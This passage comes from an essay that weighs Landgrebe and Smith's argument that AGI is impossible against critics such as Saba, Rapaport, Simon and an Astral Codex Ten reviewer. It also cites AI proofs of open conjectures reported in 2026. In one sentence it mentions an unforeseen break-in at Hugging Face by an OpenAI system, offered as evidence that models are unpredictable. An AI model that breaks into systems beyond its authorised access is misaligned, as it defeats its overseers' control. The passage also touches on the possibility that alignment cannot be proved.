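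As Smith worded it, though, the prediction looks doubtful, because a machine may not need to read its opponents. Libratus plays an approximation of an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game, someone who follows such a strategy exactly will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This remains true when the players can see each other, as long as that person's appearance reveals nothing about the cards. Libratus has no face, so a professional sitting opposite it would gain nothing by watching it. The guarantee doesn't extend to games with three or more players, but in 2019 a successor called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker.

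Perhaps Smith meant that no machine will ever read opponents as well as people do. One could test that by giving a poker program a camera and checking whether it wins more. Matching people at this may not be hard. In 2013 the psychologist Michael Slepian and his colleagues showed volunteers silent clips of players placing bets at the World Series of Poker. The volunteers judged the strength of a player's hand better than chance from arm movements, but not from the face. If arm movements reveal the strength of a hand with any regularity, machine learning is well suited to detecting the pattern.

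### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of the claim that models can't go beyond their training material. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, which would make a suitably scaled grid about as good as any arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

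On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems whose best solution is too hard to find, so people settle for an approximation. It implies that for many of these problems, no efficient program can do even slightly better than the standard methods, unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

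No model could have copied these proofs from its training data, because nobody had written them. The data did contain the techniques of earlier mathematicians, but human mathematicians learn those from the literature too. So the claim that AI can't solve novel problems is false, at least for mathematics, and so is the claim that a language model can respond only to what its training material covers. The proofs also count against the explanation in USI's report that scientific language was among the "extreme" contexts in which these models' limits would show.

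Landgrebe and Smith published their latest paper on 9 October 2026. They could hardly have covered a proof that was three days old, but they also omit the five-month-old result on unit distances. They attack benchmarks, mainly SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best models scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith count this against the models, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which made the model look worse than it was.

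Memorised answers are a problem for benchmarks, but Landgrebe and Smith say that a bad benchmark doesn't prove a lack of ability. They propose tests on material that developers hold out of training and keep renewing, and predict that machines will fail because they can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". An open conjecture meets the requirement that answers be absent from training about as well as any test could, since nobody has solved it yet.

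They could reply with an argument they made in 2024 about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and about programs that play Go. They argued that machine learning can't be genuinely creative because people are responsible for its output, just as people were responsible for building Cologne Cathedral. On this view, OpenAI's engineers deserve the credit for the proofs.

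OpenAI's engineers deserve a good deal of credit, but they had no plan of the proof, whereas the men who finished Cologne Cathedral in 1880 worked from a medieval drawing of its west front. The reply also fits badly with the definition of intelligence that Landgrebe and Smith take from the philosopher Max Scheler, in which an organism behaves intelligently when it responds appropriately to a situation that is new to it and to its species, and does so suddenly, without trial and error. Their example is a foraging parrot, and we apply the definition by looking at what the parrot does, not at who or what produced it. If the credit for a solution always passed back to the maker, evolution would deserve the credit for ours. Landgrebe and Smith could add that nothing engineered counts as intelligent, but then AGI would be impossible by definition, and they wouldn't need the mathematics of complex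 systems to rule it out.

They might instead point to the words "without trial and error", since a model may make many attempts before it finds a proof. But mathematicians also make many attempts, so on this ground the definition would exclude them too. Andrew Wiles, for example, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, announced a proof with a gap in it, and needed more than another year to repair the gap.

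Smith's remark to Haman about closed systems suggests a better defence. Mathematics has fixed rules, and a proof checker can test whether an argument obeys them, so a machine's success there may be little evidence that it could look after children in a playground or answer a heckler, two tasks that Smith and Landgrebe think no machine will manage. This defence would preserve their conclusion about AGI, but they would have to drop the claim that models can't solve new problems and specify in advance which problems are too open for a machine to solve. The poker prediction is at least an attempt to specify one.

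## How listeners and AI researchers answered

A listener liked an interview with Landgrebe and Smith but thought it skipped some obvious questions. After looking for a good rebuttal of the book and finding none, the listener asked on an internet forum whether anyone had written one. Another member recommended the book, describing it as difficult, debatable and well documented, and pointed to a review by Walid Saba. Fuller answers came over the next two years from academics and from a blog with many readers in AI safety.

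### The Astral Codex Ten review and its readers

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) was a finalist in the blog's annual contest, which keeps entrants anonymous until the vote. NCOR Wiki names the reviewer as Thomas Jefferson Snodgrass, presumably a pseudonym, since the young Mark Twain used it as one.

The reviewer was looking for the best book-length case against an imminent AI catastrophe. Some of the evidence in the review favours Landgrebe and Smith. For instance, the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all their connections but still can't model its behaviour. But the reviewer concludes that Landgrebe and Smith's case rests on "strong but leaky propositions". Nobody knows whether a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, can emulate general intelligence, or whether some undiscovered mathematics could fully describe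 complex systems. The brain also does a lot besides thinking, and nobody knows how much of it an engineer would have to copy.

The reviewer half-jokingly proposes a "Straussian reading" of Landgrebe and Smith, named after the philosopher Leo Strauss, who thought that older writers hid their real message between the lines. On this reading, they have shown that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, is impossible. People often build things they don't understand, so complexity needn't stop anyone from building an intelligent machine, but it would stop them from proving in advance that the machine is safe.

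If that's right, the argument supports the fear that Landgrebe and Smith dismiss in their book's subtitle. They can resist this conclusion because they class every machine as a logic system, whose behaviour we can predict. But a language model is predictable only in that repeating the same calculation gives the same result. Nobody can say beforehand what it will do with every new input, and OpenAI didn't foresee the break-in at Hugging Face. The reviewer asks for a lot, though, in wanting a formal guarantee, since regulators approve drugs based on trials, without a model of the whole body.

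Some people who commented on the review had heard Smith and Landgrebe speak. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten had decided against reading the book because the two "embarrassed themselves" with Hanania, who hadn't asked anything very hard. Another skipped ahead in the same recording and paraphrased a white-haired man, presumably Smith, as saying that humans can add dimensions to their thought processes, that language models probably don't write better plays than a great playwright, and that they do science terribly because they make up references. A third, who had heard the pair on Data Skeptic, said they would start with some mathematics, allude to biology, move on to how bad ChatGPT is at telling the truth, and treat the matter as proved.

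These listeners were hostile, and the one who skipped ahead admitted hearing very little. The remark about dimensions, which somebody else called word salad, makes sense to anyone who has read chapter 7 of the book, where a new kind of behaviour adds a dimension to a system's phase space. But a podcast audience hasn't read that chapter, and ChatGPT's invented references didn't make up for it, because they were a fault of the 2023 models and aren't evidence of what is mathematically impossible.

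### Saba and the word "never"

Saba was a much friendlier critic. In his written review of December 2022, Saba agrees that any AGI would need to master language and that no known mathematics can model an open conversation. He also accepts the authors' argument about driverless cars. However much data engineers collect about traffic, the cars themselves may change how traffic behaves once there are enough of them, so the data will describe roads that no longer exist. (Human drivers have this problem too, and adjust as they go.)

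Saba is stricter than Landgrebe and Smith, who accept that a chatbot can work within a narrow subject. He thinks language is all or nothing, and that narrowing the subject doesn't make a person's next remark any easier to predict. He published this within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and it has held up less well than anything else in his review.

Saba doesn't accept the word "never", which he calls "a very long time". He quotes Kant's view that everything in nature happens according to rules, even if we don't always know them, and concludes that someone may yet discover the mathematics that minds require. Landgrebe and Smith can agree with Kant about nature and still doubt that human beings can find the rules. Saba can't show that we can, but he doesn't need to, because he claims only that it might happen.

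His stronger objection is that somebody might build a mind even if nobody can model one. A programmer can write a program in Lisp, an old language of AI research, that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what such programs will do, yet they run on ordinary computers. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a Lisp program is still a logic system, because every step follows a known rule. That is true, but then knowing the rule for each step doesn't always let us predict the result, and their argument says engineers need to predict it. The history of the steam engine, their favourite machine, also supports Saba. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines.

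Saba discussed the book on *Machine Learning Street Talk* the same month. According to the programme note, he agreed with the argument but was optimistic about new mathematics, and Keith Duggar, who was on the panel, suggested that an AGI might discover the mathematics to create itself. An AGI couldn't do this before it existed, but a lesser AI could, and that idea looks less odd since AI began proving open conjectures. According to the note, Saba also admired how much language these systems learn from text alone. He thought that Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and a thousand other bright engineers couldn't have matched it by hand. This is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can model language, unless a system can acquire an ability that its engineers couldn't have written down.

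### Rapaport's rebuttal

The most thorough criticism came from William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) says he thinks Landgrebe and Smith conflate the claim that we know no mathematical method for modelling complex systems with the claim that there can't be one. He argues that they need the second claim but have evidence only for the first, and that they often state only the first, as when they say that no "existing" form of mathematics will do. They also say that leading physicists have ruled out a big enough revolution in mathematics, which he calls an appeal to authority. He adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

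He also points out that they omit some existing methods. They list three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he adds three more, including relevance logic, which researchers at Buffalo had been using in AI for about forty years.

Landgrebe and Smith use the halting problem as their model of a mathematical impossibility, so Rapaport asks for a proof like Turing's. That proof goes roughly as follows. Suppose somebody writes a program H that can always tell whether any given program will eventually stop. We can then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's output. If the output is that D will stop, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. No future discovery will change this, because assuming that H exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith never derive a contradiction from the assumption that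 somebody has built an AGI.

Plenty of scientific claims are well supported without a proof, but a forecast from the failures of past mathematicians hardly justifies "never".

Rapaport also questions whether anyone needs to emulate the brain. In his usage, one system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and emulates it if it also works in the same way. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave the example that we can't program a computer to follow Garry Kasparov's thoughts, but we can program one that beats him at chess. Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers want a simulation, and that it only has to fall within the wide range of human ability.

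Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as imitating the behaviour of one thing by means of another. Rapaport takes them to mean copying the brain's inner workings, though their definition fits simulation at least as well. Either reading creates a problem for their argument. If they mean that engineers must copy the brain's workings, they haven't shown that this is the only way to build a machine that copes as well as people do. If they mean only that engineers must match what people can do, the claim is true by definition but doesn't imply that anyone needs a model of the brain.

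People don't have complete models of the world they live in either. Rapaport quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that a model has to leave things out because anyone who tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. A balloonist doesn't track every atom of gas in the balloon, and trying to would make her fly worse. People also misunderstand puns and freeze in emergencies, the same failures that Landgrebe and Smith expect of machines. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough. But he didn't admire ChatGPT. He thought that its apparent insights were already in its data, a view that the proofs of 2026 have made outdated. He expected progress to come from combining deep learning with older programs that reason by explicit rules.

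Landgrebe and Smith replied in the 2024 symposium that they had never asked for perfection. They counted 33 uses of "perfect" and related words in Rapaport's essay and attributed them to his own fascination with the idea. They wrote that we can't model any complex system, not even the one that lets a foraging parrot master a new situation, and so have no idea how to produce the emulation "at any level of exactness".

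Smith and Landgrebe are right about their definition, since in the book an adequate model may be approximate as long as its errors don't matter for the purpose. But Rapaport had grounds for saying that they demand perfection. They also write there that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that is to replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, although there is no such proof for human drivers. If approximation is allowed, they have to explain why no approximation could do as well as a person. "We have no idea how" doesn't explain this, and it is the weaker of the two claims that Rapaport had told them to keep apart. They also don't address his distinction between simulation and emulation, so their reply corrects his summary of their argument but doesn't answer his main objections.

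Landgrebe and Smith did no better in two smaller exchanges. Their account of complex systems cites a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek. Rapaport noticed that these three describe such systems as "algorithmic" and call it incorrect to say that they will never be understood. Landgrebe and Smith answered that the word refers to algorithms that run in nature, whose laws we can't work out. This explains "algorithmic" but hardly addresses the textbook's rejection of the claim that complex systems will never be understood. Rapaport had also asked what turbulence has to do with cognition, and they replied that the blood vessels that keep neurons going are full of it. Blood can become turbulent in large arteries, but it flows too slowly in the tiny vessels that feed neurons. In any case, a laptop would overheat without the turbulent air from its fan, but nobody has to model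 that air to know what the laptop will calculate.

### Simon's objection and an example of chaos

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) called the book "formidable" and its master argument original. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, he picks out Landgrebe and Smith's short argument that no program can model a complex system. They say that any program combines simple computable functions, so it only models a logic system, and when it runs it becomes a process in the computer, which is a logic system too.

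Simon replies that this confuses the computer with the thing it models. A computer needn't be complex to model something complex, just as it doesn't get wet when it models a storm. His example is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rule is very short, but in general we have to run the program to see what a pattern will do.

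Landgrebe and Smith answered that such programs only mimic some aspects of a complex system's output. They compared the programs to Penrose tilings, which never repeat although a simple rule generates them, and said that producing similar output doesn't create a complex system. But Simon had said that a computer can model something complex, not that it becomes complex. They replied that mathematics can't model a complex system, which is the claim in dispute. Besides, their definition of AGI requires only that a machine cope about as well as people do, so a machine that did this would qualify even if its output were mimicry.

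They also write in the book that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport took this as a remark about how long the computation would take, but it describes chaos, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to see it. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it by

$$4x(1-x)$$

and repeat. Here are two runs, one from 0.2 and the other from 0.2001:

| Step | From 0.2 | From 0.2001 | Gap |
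|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 | 0.0039 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.0312 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |
| 11 | 0.5039 | 0.7484 | 0.2444 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.7431 |

The runs stay close for about eight steps and clearly differ by the tenth. Three steps later, one is almost at zero and the other is near three quarters. While the gap is small, it doubles at each step on average, so measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

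Suppose the run from 0.2 is a natural system and the run from 0.2001 is our model of it, with a small measurement error. The model is useless as a forecast after about ten steps, but it is still a good example of the same kind of system. From nearly every starting value, a long run spends about a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. Someone who saw only the two lists of numbers couldn't tell which was the original.

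Simon draws the same distinction with hurricanes. Forecasters can produce a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do, even though they can't say exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that programmers write good pinball games without being able to predict where a real ball will go. Similarly, building an AGI doesn't require predicting what a particular person will do next, and the AGI needn't even pass for human. Simon recalls that people made music with a 1980s drum machine even though it couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

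Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object, as they do about Ole Peters's gamble, that a toy case is too regular to represent a real complex system. We know the rule that governs the toy case but not the brain's. This difference is important, but it comes from our ignorance of the brain, not from chaos.

Simon also credits Landgrebe and Smith with an argument that our brains can't be computers. The premises are that some complex systems can't be adequately modelled, that a computer could cope with them only by modelling them adequately, and that we do cope with them. Simon answers that we mostly muddle through. For example, we can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so we pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the argument isn't theirs, agreed that it is flawed, and added that its first premise is false for the reasons given in their book. This must be a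 slip, since that premise is the book's main claim. Even without the slip, their agreement with Simon is awkward, because if people cope without adequate models, a machine might too.

### Abilities that nobody designed

Several of these objections depend on whether engineers can produce an ability without knowing how it works. Landgrebe and Smith discussed this with Noah Carl and Emil Kirkegaard on the Aporia podcast. The programme note for Aporia's *Debate* lists "Explicit vs Implicit Engineering in AI" as a topic but doesn't include what anyone said about it. According to the timestamps, they spent a little over a minute on it before moving on to the limits of machine learning.

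Two commenters on Astral Codex Ten had argued about much the same thing. One said that computers do only what we explicitly tell them to do. The other asked what happens when someone tells a computer to set up a function with 175 billion parameters and then remove whatever doesn't help it describe a body of data. The first replied that this is purely deterministic and that the function behaves as its programmer wrote it. But the programmer wrote only the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The model's abilities depend on the values that procedure produces, which Saba's thousand engineers couldn't have written down.

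Another commenter recalled a circuit that wouldn't work without a part that was supposedly isolated from the rest. This sounds like an experiment from the 1990s by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex. He used random variation and selection to arrange the cells of a chip so that it could tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit worked, but it stopped working properly if he disabled certain cells that had no connection to the others. No engineer would have designed it that way, and Thompson had trouble explaining how it worked.

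Landgrebe and Smith say the limit they see in human mathematics also applies to models produced by optimisation, but it is unclear why it should restrict what a search can find when nobody needs to understand the result. They would instead have to argue that training data can never represent the world well enough, which people can test.

In the interview that Doom Debates replayed, Landgrebe said that an AI system could in theory consist of living matter, but that its makers would still need a model of how to make it. Shapira broke in to say that this was "rapidly going off the rails". Breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs without a model of a wolf's brain, by keeping the animals that behaved as they wanted. In their reply to the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that we can create intelligence without mathematics, for example by having children. They would say that parents and breeders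 start with living things that evolution has already largely shaped. A neural network starts with random numbers and a great deal of human writing, and we find out whether that is enough by training one.
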